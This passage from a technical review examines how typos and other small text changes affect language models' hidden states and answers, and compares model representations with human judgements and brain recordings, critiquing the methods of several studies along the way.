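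The models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that each model answered correctly, so accuracy on clean text was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer, which makes the typo more harmful than one in a random place.

They also looked for "typo neurons", units in the feed-forward steps that were more active for the typo than for either the clean text or the control. They switched off the 0.5% of units with the largest difference. The table shows the accuracy of the Gemma 2 models.

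| Model | Clean text | One typo | Clean text, typo neurons off | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random units changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, so the selected units are important. But switching off the selected units lowered accuracy on clean text at least as much as on text with typos. The researchers suggest that these units also process general features of grammar and word structure. These results therefore don't establish that the models have a dedicated mechanism for repairing typos.

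Gemma 2 had many of these units in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in their late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, which combine information from the wider context. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite the typo, more of the units between 20% and 40% of the way through the model were active than when it failed. That fits the idea that context helps repair the word, though the comparison used only 100 examples of each outcome.

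### How far the disturbance spreads

These models process text from left to right, so a typo can't affect the states of earlier tokens. A later token starts with the same vector as before, and its hidden states can change only through attention, which also brings in information from many other tokens. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that an ordinary typo causes a large shift at the altered token, but the shift fades within about ten tokens.

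Models also damp some disturbances from layer to layer. Researchers can test this without changing the text by rotating a hidden state at an early layer by a chosen angle and letting the model finish its calculation. If they rotate it in a random direction, the states near the end of the model barely move until the angle is fairly large. The range of angles that have little effect is called an activation plateau.

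The size of this range depends on the direction. In tests with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, turning a state from English towards Mandarin had a strong effect at much smaller angles than turning it in a random direction. The change a typo makes is also not random. It may move "young" towards "you", which has its own meaning, so we can't assume that the model damps it as it would damp random noise.

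### Six kinds of change in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured the effects of several kinds of change on both predictions and hidden states. They used 300 passages from Wikipedia, four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two small versions of Qwen2.5. They altered the text in six ways:

- replacing characters at random
- replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard
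- replacing tokens at random
- replacing words at random
- replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary
- shuffling the tokens in one stretch of the text

Only infrequent keyboard typos and good synonyms come close to being small changes. A person couldn't ignore random words or shuffled text either.

The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2. Loss is the average per token and was 3.92 on clean text. Output divergence is the share of the model's continuation that would need editing to match its continuation of the clean text.

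| Change | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

At the 5% rate, keyboard typos raised the loss from 3.92 to 5.91, or perplexity from about 50 to about 370. They also changed the continuation far more than random words did. But the typo rate applies to each character, so 5% typos alter more words than replacing 5% of words does. A five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one typo at a rate of 5% per letter, and an 83% chance at 30%. The table therefore can't show that a typo in a word does more damage than replacing that word with a random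 one.

More damage didn't always increase the loss. When the rate of keyboard typos rose from 30% to 50%, the loss fell from 7.19 to 6.96, although the continuations diverged even further. The loss likely fell because the tokenizer cuts badly garbled words into very short pieces, and there are fewer plausible candidates for a single letter than for a whole word. If so, the lower loss doesn't mean the model handled the text better.

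Output divergence also has a weakness. A Wikipedia passage has no single correct continuation, so two continuations can share few words and both be sensible.

### Why a typo upsets the comparison of hidden states

Chan and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar GPT-2's hidden states were on clean and altered text. Similarity generally fell as they altered more of the text. It was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos, and fairly high for shuffled tokens. This seems to suggest that typos disturb the model's representations more than shuffling tokens does.

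The comparison is unreliable, though, because a typo can change the number of tokens. Suppose every word in "Is a foal a young horse?" is one token, and the typo turns "young" into "you" and "neg". If researchers compare the two versions row by row, they get these pairs:

| Row | Original | With the typo |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Is / a / foal / a | Is / a / foal / a |
| 5 | young | you |
| 6 | horse | neg |
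| 7 | ? | horse |

From the fifth row on, no token is paired with its counterpart in the other version, so CKA would be lower even if the model represented "horse" in exactly the same way in both. Chan and colleagues cut all the texts to the same length, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't realign the tokens. They acknowledge that the figures for character errors, typos, words and synonyms combine changes in representation with changes in position.

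*From Tokens to Words* avoids the problem by comparing the last piece of each word. Researchers could apply the same idea to whole passages by matching the texts word by word before calculating CKA.

Chan and colleagues also made one internal comparison that keeps the tokens aligned. They replaced tokens at the same positions in GPT-2's input, either at random or by searching for replacements that raise the loss. At the 30% replacement rate, the search raised the loss to 11.03 and random replacements raised it to 8.52. The search also made the hidden states less similar to the clean ones than random replacements did, so the internal disturbance depends on which replacements are chosen as well as how many there are. The search also caused a higher loss than random replacements in the other five models, but Chan and colleagues didn't compare those models' hidden states.

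In another aligned test, the researchers ran GPT-2 on altered text but replaced one attention head's output with its output from the clean text. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to generally restored more of GPT-2's original performance than other heads, even after the researchers accounted for the heads' layer and strength. They tested only random and shuffled tokens, so it is unclear whether the same heads help with typos.

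### Reading truth from altered statements

A change in the hidden states matters more if it destroys information the model needs. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether true and false statements can still be told apart inside a model when their wording or spelling changes.

They used ten models from four families: Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2. The statements came from four collections. True-False contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals. For the other three, MMLU, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA, they joined each question to one of its possible answers, right or wrong.

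They measured the distinction between true and false in three ways:

- **Linear probe:** a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state of the final token.
- **Non-linear probe:** a small neural network that reads the same hidden state.
- **P(True):** the researchers show the model six solved examples, ask whether the statement is correct, and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies.

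Haller and colleagues made one to five random character edits per statement and inserted stray punctuation at intervals ranging from 25 characters to 5. They also negated the statements, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each kind of altered text. Earlier studies had often trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another. If such a probe fails, the model may still distinguish true from false in a way the probe never learned. Training new probes largely avoids this problem, since each probe could learn from statements altered in the same way as the ones it was tested on.

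On clean True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The non-linear probe's AUC on the same model ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four collections. Haller and colleagues plotted the AUC for each version of a collection against the average perplexity of its statements and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means truth became harder to detect as the text became less familiar to the model.

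The table gives the slopes for the non-linear probe, with standard errors.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenbookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 ± 0.06 | −0.78 ± 0.13 | −0.44 ± 0.05 | −0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −0.75 ± 0.17 | −0.73 ± 0.15 | −1.30 ± 0.28 |
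| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 ± 0.18 | −0.45 ± 0.13 | −0.47 ± 0.15 | −0.40 ± 0.17 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.38 ± 0.09 | −0.50 ± 0.19 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 ± 0.15 | −0.54 ± 0.17 | −0.66 ± 0.23 | −1.66 ± 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |

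All the Llama and OLMo slopes are negative, and most are clearly different from zero. The linear probe and P(True) also gave mostly negative slopes. P(True) is a useful check because it uses the model's own reply. Its slope for Llama 3.1 8B on True-False was −0.64, so the alterations affected what the model would say as well as what a probe could detect.

Haller and colleagues also tested MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The AUC was higher for these questions but fell about as steeply as on the full set. A correct answer to the original question therefore doesn't guarantee that the distinction between true and false will survive an alteration.

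### What the slopes can't show

The slopes are hard to convert into a loss of AUC. Haller and colleagues describe them as standardised, but if they had standardised both variables in the usual way, no slope could be steeper than −1. The direction of the slopes is therefore more useful than their size.

A slope also depends on how much the perplexity rises. If the same typos lower two models' AUC by 0.1 but raise one model's perplexity half as much as the other's, that model's slope will be twice as steep. This could partly explain why Llama 3.1 70B has by far the steepest slopes in the table. With P(True), however, its slope on True-False was −0.37, flatter than the 8B model's. The evidence doesn't settle whether larger models represent truth less robustly.

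The results for Gemma 3 are equally uncertain. None of the 4B model's slopes in the table differs clearly from zero, which conflicts with the paper's claim that representations degrade in every model. But a flat slope doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the score of a probe that performs badly on clean text can't fall much further. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, as its AUC started at only 0.59. With the linear probe, most of Gemma's slopes were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which would also be the result if the probe performed at chance throughout.

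Differences between subjects raise a similar problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −2.04 for high-school world history and −0.57 for sociology. The history questions were about eleven times as long, so one to five character edits damaged a much smaller share of the text and probably raised its average perplexity less, which alone could make the slope steeper. Haller and colleagues also found that subjects with lower perplexity were not more robust, and inferred that more training data may not help. This pattern, too, may be partly due to their measure, since a 50% rise adds 10 to a perplexity of 20 but only 2.5 to a perplexity of 5.

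### Whether small changes cause the decline

Several of the alterations are not small changes. Negation reverses the truth of a statement, a translation replaces almost every word, and an unusual word order takes readers more effort. If these edits produced the slopes, we could infer little about typos from the results.

Haller and colleagues examined each alteration separately for Llama 3.1 8B on True-False. Negation didn't change perplexity or the trained probes' AUC, though it lowered the AUC for P(True). Translation lowered the probes' AUC considerably but hardly raised perplexity, so it adds low AUC values at the familiar end of the plot and makes the line flatter. Neither alteration can explain the negative slope.

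The decline comes from typos, stray punctuation and the Yoda word order, for which AUC fell in proportion to the rise in perplexity. The harshest versions are far from ordinary noise. Five character edits can damage most of the words in a short statement, and a punctuation mark after every five characters would make text hard for people to read. The slopes show that truth becomes harder to read from the model as the damage increases, but they don't show that a single typo makes it unreadable.

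Some typos may also remove the information for people. A wrong letter in the name of a little-known city can leave a reader unsure which city the statement is about. No one asked people to judge the altered statements. The choice of layer may also exaggerate the loss. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each model on clean text and used it for the altered text too. If a model needs more layers to work out a damaged statement, the probe may be reading the hidden state too early.

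They conclude that models learn shallow knowledge, tied to the form in which it appeared in training. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a model that has learned the fact well and sometimes fails to recognise a misspelt name.

### Counting the concepts that a typo activates

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often interpret these features as concepts, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

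Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos. Each character was a separate token, so replacing a letter didn't change how the text was split. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text. This shows that typos can alter hidden states without changing how words are split, at least in a model that, unlike ordinary ones, was trained on text without typos.

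The number of active features also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words contained a typo. This loss is surprisingly large, since accuracy in the tests by Hu and colleagues stayed roughly level until about 12% of words contained an error. Something else in the set-up may have contributed.

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that distract the model. But the features belong to the autoencoder, which describes the model's hidden states only approximately. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found that tiny edits chosen by a search can usually change these concept labels without notably affecting the model's hidden states. A change in the labels is therefore weak evidence of a comparable change in the model.

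### Whether truth collapses or the shift fades

Haller and colleagues write that representations of truth "collapse" as text becomes less familiar. But the disturbance from an ordinary typo fades within about ten tokens, which suggests most of the text should be unaffected. Both findings can be right because they involve different amounts of damage to the text, different tokens and different measures.

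The disturbance fades after a single typo, but the declining AUC also reflects statements with several typos or regular stray punctuation. In those statements, each new error causes another disturbance before the last one has disappeared. The probes also read only the final token. In a short statement, almost any typo is within ten tokens of the end, so the disturbance may not have faded by then.

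A hidden state can also lose a lot of information when it turns by only a small angle. Suppose a hidden state has a length of 100, and true and false statements differ along one direction, with true ones at +2 and false ones at −2. Turning the state by 2 degrees moves it a distance of about 3.5. If all of that movement is along this direction and toward the false statements, a true statement goes from +2 to −1.5, which is close to the value for false ones.

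A random movement would do almost no harm. A hidden state in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a random movement of 3.5 would typically shift the state by only 3.5 / √4096, or about 0.05, along the direction that separates true statements from false ones. For a small movement to cause the decline in AUC, typos would have to move the state largely in directions that carry meaning. That is plausible when a typo turns one word into pieces of others, but Haller and colleagues didn't measure whether it happens.

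The effect on later tokens might fade because the model has repaired the word or, less reassuringly, because those tokens took little information from it in the first place. In "The foal is a youneg horse", the state for "horse" might be almost the same whether the model has recovered "young" or ignored it. The angle can't distinguish these cases, but a probe trained to read the animal's age could.

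This reconciliation is an inference, since none of the experiments measured fading and truth on the same text. A direct test would put one typo at different distances from the end of the same statements, then add more typos one at a time. It would use only statements that people can still judge correctly, and record both the angle and the AUC at the final token. If the AUC recovered as the typo moved further from the end, the two findings would be consistent. If the AUC stayed low while the angle shrank, the model would have lost the information even though its later hidden states looked almost normal.

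## Comparing model representations with human ones

If models change their answers more often than people because they encode language differently, comparing the two encodings should reveal the difference. Researchers can read a model's hidden states directly, but they have to infer human representations from what people judge to be similar, how they read, or how their brains respond.

### How to infer what people represent

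Researchers most often estimate human representations by asking people which things are alike. A program then fits a position for each concept, often in a space with dozens of dimensions, so that concepts people judge to be similar lie close together. Researchers use these positions as the estimate.

Eye movements and reading times show when a text takes effort to read, as in the experiments with swapped letters, but they reveal little about what the reader understood. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The signal is slow, so an experiment may yield only one number per voxel for a whole sentence.

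Researchers can study a model's representations by reading its hidden states or by asking it the same questions they ask people, and a model can look human-like by one method but not by another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how people and models organise 30 concepts, using lists of features, choices among three concepts, and ratings of pairs. The structure inferred from one model's choices among three concepts accounted for 80% of the variance in the structure inferred from people's choices. But the models' structures changed with the method, and one model's pair ratings didn't reliably separate living from nonliving things.

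### Is "rat" or "meow" closer to "cat"?

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared how 32 open-weight models and people match a word to one of two others. The human answers came from 1,322 people, with at least 17 judgements for each of 2,539 word triplets. To get a model's choice, the researchers fed it the three words separately and picked the option whose hidden state was at the smaller angle to that of the first word. Given "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but all the models without instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, chose "rat".

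The table shows how often some of the models agreed with the human majority. For hidden states, it gives the layer with the best result. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked the model the question in words.

| Model | Hidden states before instruction training | Hidden states after | Written answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
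| Llama 3.2 1B | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, so the hidden states of even small models come close to human agreement. The small models' written answers fall well short of that level. Llama 3.2 1B's answers were no better than guessing, although its hidden states contained enough information to agree with people on four triplets out of five.

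A model can reach human-level agreement without fully capturing the majority's view, since a model that had captured it would score 100%. Suppose people are unanimous on half the triplets and split 64 to 36 on the rest. The average person then agrees with the majority 82% of the time and never contradicts a unanimous group. A model that scores 82% on both halves has the same average, but it contradicts everyone on 18% of the unanimous triplets.

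Linhardt and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch. They compared how clearly each model preferred one word with how strongly people agreed, and the correlation was below 0.4 for every model. If different triplets are close calls for people and for models, a typo that disturbed both equally would still change their answers on different triplets.

### Counting shared neurons

A model can also represent two concepts as similar by using many of the same units for both. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested this with three sizes of Pythia, a family of open-weight models:

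1. For each concept, such as "cat", they had another language model write sentences about it.
2. They ran 400 of these sentences through Pythia, along with 1,000 sentences about other concepts.
3. They selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the two sets, and called them the concept's "expert neurons".
4. For each pair of concepts, they divided the number of expert neurons that both have by the number that at least one has.
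5. They compared this overlap with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words.

If "cat" and "dog" have 100 expert neurons each and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The rank correlation between overlap and human ratings was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for 1 billion and 0.79 for 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. The conference abstract of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* describes the agreement between models and people as "matching inter-human alignment levels", which slightly overstates it if the phrase refers to these figures.

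The more usual method, comparing the angles between hidden states for single words, gave correlations of at most 0.25. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that neurons are the better basis for comparison. However, they computed the angles from the final layer, using words without context, while the neuron method used 400 sentences per concept. Linhardt and colleagues also used words without context, but they picked the best layer and found close agreement with people. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the gap.

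Averaging over hundreds of sentences makes the neuron method stable. When the researchers drew different sentences for the same concept, about 80% of the expert neurons overlapped. Averaging also makes the method unsuitable for measuring sensitivity to small input changes, since a typo in one sentence would hardly affect the result.

### Which models are most human-like

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for which model features predict agreement with people. They asked 77 open-weight models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 of these questions about 128 objects, such as "lion" and "banjo".

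From the answers, they placed the objects in a space of 30 dimensions, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the corresponding human space as closely as possible. They scored the fit as

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting) / (total squared spread of the human positions)

The score is 1 if every object ends up exactly where people place it. Models with instruction training scored significantly higher than those without. The number of parameters had limited influence once the researchers accounted for the other features.

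The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. As *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) explains, these people compared photographs, while the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested received words. A person may group a lion with a banjo because both are golden brown, which the words alone don't suggest. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference between pictures and words.

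Instruction training could also raise the score just by making models better at answering questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Linhardt and colleagues found that instruction training also improved agreement in the hidden states of some models, by 11 to 14 percentage points in Qwen2.5.

### Why agreement on clean words is not enough

A language model and a person can represent the same similarities between inputs but differ in how easily a small input change affects them. Similarly, two maps can show the same distance between every pair of cities, but if one prints each city's name once and the other prints it again in the margin, the same smudge can make a city impossible to find on only the first map. Comparing the model's and the person's representations of unchanged inputs alone would not reveal this kind of difference.

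A model's representations can match a person's and still be more sensitive to small input changes. Suppose a person and a model both place "cat" at 1, "dog" at 2 and "car" at 8 on some scale, so their similarity judgements match perfectly. If the misspelling "caat" lands at 1.1 for the person and at 7 for the model, the model is far more sensitive. Similarity studies that compare only correctly spelt words can't reveal this, because sensitivity is the distance between a word and its altered version.

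Instruction training made models' similarity judgements more human-like, but in the survey experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues, models trained on human feedback reacted more strongly to letter errors than their counterparts without that training. This suggests that training can make similarity judgements more human-like without making models less sensitive to small input changes, but only tentatively, because the two findings come from different models and somewhat different kinds of training.

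Vision research provides a larger test. Studdiford and colleagues cite earlier work that links human-like representations to resistance against adversarial examples. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this link in 144 image models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They compared each model's average score on benchmarks of similarity to brain recordings or human behaviour with its accuracy on images altered by a strong set of attacks.

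Image models' agreement with brain recordings explained at most 9% of the variance in their accuracy under attack, and their agreement with behaviour explained at most 6%. With the largest changes tested, which were only 1 step on the 255-step pixel scale, these figures fell to 3% and 0%. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure how a model processes texture. A general resemblance to people is therefore a weak predictor of how an image model will respond to an attack, though a specific resemblance may be a better one. It is unknown whether this also holds for language models.

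### Scrambled sentences in the scanner

Researchers have to alter what people read to learn how sensitive human representations are. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) did this with 47 people, who read twelve-word strings one word at a time in an fMRI scanner. Some strings were ordinary sentences, and in others the researchers had swapped neighbouring words one, three, five or seven times. After seven swaps, one sentence read "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts".

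The table shows the average response of the language network, a group of brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. The numbers are percentage changes in the signal compared with when participants looked at a screen showing only a fixation mark.

| Text | Experiment 1 (16 people) | Experiment 2 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| One swap | 1.13 | 0.93 |
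| Three swaps | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Five swaps | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Seven swaps | 1.12 | – |
| Related words moved far apart | – | 0.55 |
| Unconnected words | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Swapping neighbouring words did not measurably weaken the response. It fell only when the researchers separated words that belong together, such as an adjective and its noun. People still noticed the swaps. On a scale from 1 to 7, a single swap lowered another group's ratings of how natural the sentences were by about 2 points. Brain areas involved in many kinds of effortful tasks also became more active as the number of swaps rose to five. This fits the eye-tracking results for swapped letters.

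Mollica and colleagues measured the strength of people's brain responses to sentences with words slightly out of order, not the pattern of those responses across voxels. Two unrelated sentences can produce equally strong responses, so a constant strength doesn't show that people's representations of a sentence barely change when its words are reordered slightly. The equivalent in a model would be comparing the lengths of two hidden states without checking the angle between them.

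Researchers also disagree about why the response stays strong. Mollica and colleagues argue that the network combines nearby words into meanings regardless of their exact order. They doubt that participants mentally restored the sentences, because people who tried to do so in an untimed online task found it harder with each additional swap. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* argues that readers can restore locally scrambled sentences as they read, so the strong response may result from successful repair. On either explanation, people handle these swaps well, but most are too noticeable to count as small changes.

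### Altering the sentence only for the model

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, used a method that connects hidden states to brain data directly. Ten people had read 627 ordinary sentences in a scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and used 80% of them to fit a linear formula that predicts each voxel's response from the model's hidden state. They then tested the formula on the other 20%:

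brain score = correlation between W × h(altered sentence) and the brain's response to the original sentence

Here h is GPT-2's hidden state for the final token and W contains the fitted weights. In the test, GPT-2 received altered sentences, but the brain data always came from people reading the originals.

| Sentence that GPT-2 received | Brain score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 |
| One swap of neighbouring words | 0.32 |
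| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Function words only, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Brain recordings are noisy, so a score of 0.35 is better than it may look. The researchers estimated that even other people's responses would predict a person's voxels with a correlation of only about 0.32.

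The paraphrases are closest to small changes. They reduced the score by 11%, and a single swap reduced it by 8%. Both reductions were statistically significant, so even edits that keep most of the meaning make GPT-2's hidden states worse at predicting brain activity.

This still doesn't show that GPT-2 is more sensitive than people, because nobody scanned the participants while they read the paraphrases. If their brain responses had shifted in the same way as GPT-2's hidden states, the model's score against the old recordings would fall even though it still tracked people.

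A mapping fitted to clean text could also fail on altered text just because the hidden states differ from those it was fitted to. To check this, Kauf and colleagues fitted new mappings to the altered sentences, much as Haller and colleagues trained new probes. The pattern of results stayed largely the same, which ruled out this mismatch as the main cause.

The brain score is also too coarse to detect many differences that change the answer to a question. It depends mostly on which content words a sentence contains. Reversing the word order left three quarters of the score intact, even though "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ in who got hurt. A model could therefore match brain data well and still fail to distinguish who did what.

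Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that a small set of directions in a model's hidden states is enough to predict the brain activity of people listening to language. These are not the directions in which the hidden states vary most. A typo could therefore move a hidden state a long way in other directions without affecting how well the hidden states predict brain activity.

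### Choosing inputs that expose differences

Ordinary sentences are a weak test because models that work quite differently can agree on most of them. In 2023, Tal Golan and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of sentences where two language models disagreed about which was more probable, then asked people which seemed more natural. GPT-2 matched people's choices best among the models they tested, but the pairs exposed clear failures in it too. The experiment doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes, because the two sentences in a pair can differ in meaning.

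Vision researchers have taken this approach further, since they can adjust a picture by tiny steps. One method is to search for different inputs that a model represents in nearly the same way. In a 2023 study of vision and hearing networks, Jenelle Feather and colleagues altered noise until a network's internal response to it nearly matched its response to a natural picture or sound. People often could not recognise the result. Training had therefore left the networks insensitive to differences that matter a great deal to people, so a model can be less sensitive than people to some changes even if it is more sensitive to others.

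The opposite method looks for changes that people can't see but that strongly affect a model. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, applied it to image networks that predict brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, and concentrated on areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. For each voxel, they defined the model's sensitivity as the largest change in its predicted response r that an alteration δ of limited size can cause:

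s = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Fourteen standard networks predicted the brain recordings about equally well but differed widely in their sensitivity to small image changes. A carefully chosen alteration, too faint for people to notice, could move the prediction for a face photograph far outside the normal range. Shuffling it removed nearly all of its effect. An alteration designed for one standard network usually had little effect on the others, so each network seems to have its own weaknesses. If these weaknesses came from the brain data, the networks should have shared them.

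McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested networks trained on adversarial examples. These predicted the brain recordings about as accurately but were much less sensitive. Their predictions changed only when the pictures were altered more. These larger alterations also affected other networks and made sense to a human observer. For instance, an alteration meant to raise the predicted response of the face area made the picture look more like a face.

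The researchers conclude that robust training brings models closer to the brain. The lower sensitivity is weak evidence for this, because the training was designed to produce it. The face-like changes are better evidence, because they were not a goal of the training. But nobody has recorded how the brain responds to the altered pictures in this experiment, so the conclusion is still a prediction. We also can't assume that the brain ignores every change a person fails to notice, because faint alterations slightly shifted people's choices in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues.

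### What a decisive language experiment would measure

These search methods are difficult to transfer to text, because a program can't make a letter slightly different. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, found a way around this by fixing the allowed edits in advance, such as swapping two letters inside a word or replacing a word with a synonym. A program then searches for the edit that changes a model's output probabilities m(x) the least:

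x* = the x′ that minimises Σ |m(x) − m(x′)|, where x′ ≠ x

The researchers then gave the edited text to a second model and checked whether its answer also stayed the same. Edits that didn't change smaller models' answers tended not to change large models' answers either, but some edits that had no effect on large models did change the answers of smaller ones. Giving the edited text to people instead of a second model would show whether the same edits leave their answers unchanged. Searching instead for the edits that change the model's output the most, and testing them on people, would show which of the model's sensitivities people share.

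That would still compare only answers. To compare representations, researchers would have to measure people and models on the same original and altered sentences, then put both on a common scale. One candidate is

relative shift = [d(original, altered) − d(original, repeat)] / [d(original, unrelated) − d(original, repeat)]

where d is the distance between two brain patterns or two hidden states. The result is 0 if an edit has no more effect than presenting the same sentence again, and 1 if it makes the sentence as different as an unrelated one. Suppose the distances in a person's brain are 0.60 for a repeat, 0.62 for a typo and 0.80 for an unrelated sentence. The relative shift is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. If a model's distances are 0, 0.10 and 0.50, its relative shift is 0.2, twice as large.

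The brain figures in this example also show why the experiment is hard. The effect of the typo is tiny compared with the difference between two readings of the same sentence, so researchers would need many repetitions, but readers who see a sentence often enough will remember it. The result would also depend on which brain areas and model layers researchers compare, so they would have to choose these in advance. They would also have to check separately whether the information needed for an answer survives the edit.

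A cheaper version could use the word triplets from *Cat, Rat, Meow*. Researchers would misspell one word in each triplet, ask new groups of people to judge the original and misspelt versions, and use the models' hidden states to compute their choices for the same versions. They would exclude any misspelling that people couldn't identify. Researchers would still be inferring human representations from judgements alone, but they would at least be testing people and models with the same change.

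No study found so far has run either version. Mollica and colleagues altered sentences for people, and Kauf and colleagues altered them for a model, but neither group measured both people and a model under the same changes. The existing evidence shows that models and people organise unaltered words in similar ways, but not whether a typo moves a model's representation further than a reader's.

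## Working out why models and people differ

Four causes could explain why a small change moves a model more than a person, and several may act at once. Each should have a different remedy, so researchers can test them separately.

| Possible cause | What should make the model steadier | What kind of difference from people it is |
|---|---|---|
| Token splitting | Letting the model read bytes or characters | Input format |
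| Training frequency | Training on more misspelt and unusual text | Training history |
| Overlapping features | Storing the same features in more dimensions | Arrangement of the representation, which brains may share |
| Non-robust features in text | Training that makes such patterns useless for prediction | Content of the representation |

Any explanation also has to account for two findings that seem to contradict each other. Models can restore text so scrambled that people struggle with it, but they sometimes ignore a change that reverses a sentence's meaning.

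### Token splitting

A typo can replace a word's token with several unrelated ones. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, show how tokenizers in common use cut "doctor" and a misspelling of it:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct / ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do / ct / ro |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc / tro |
| Comma | do / ctor | doc / tro |

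In "doctro", a reader sees the letters of "doctor" with the last two swapped, but none of these models receives any of the tokens it would have received for "doctor". The tokens of a misspelled word can also be words themselves. In an example from *From Tokens to Words*, an extra "f" splits "development" into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment".

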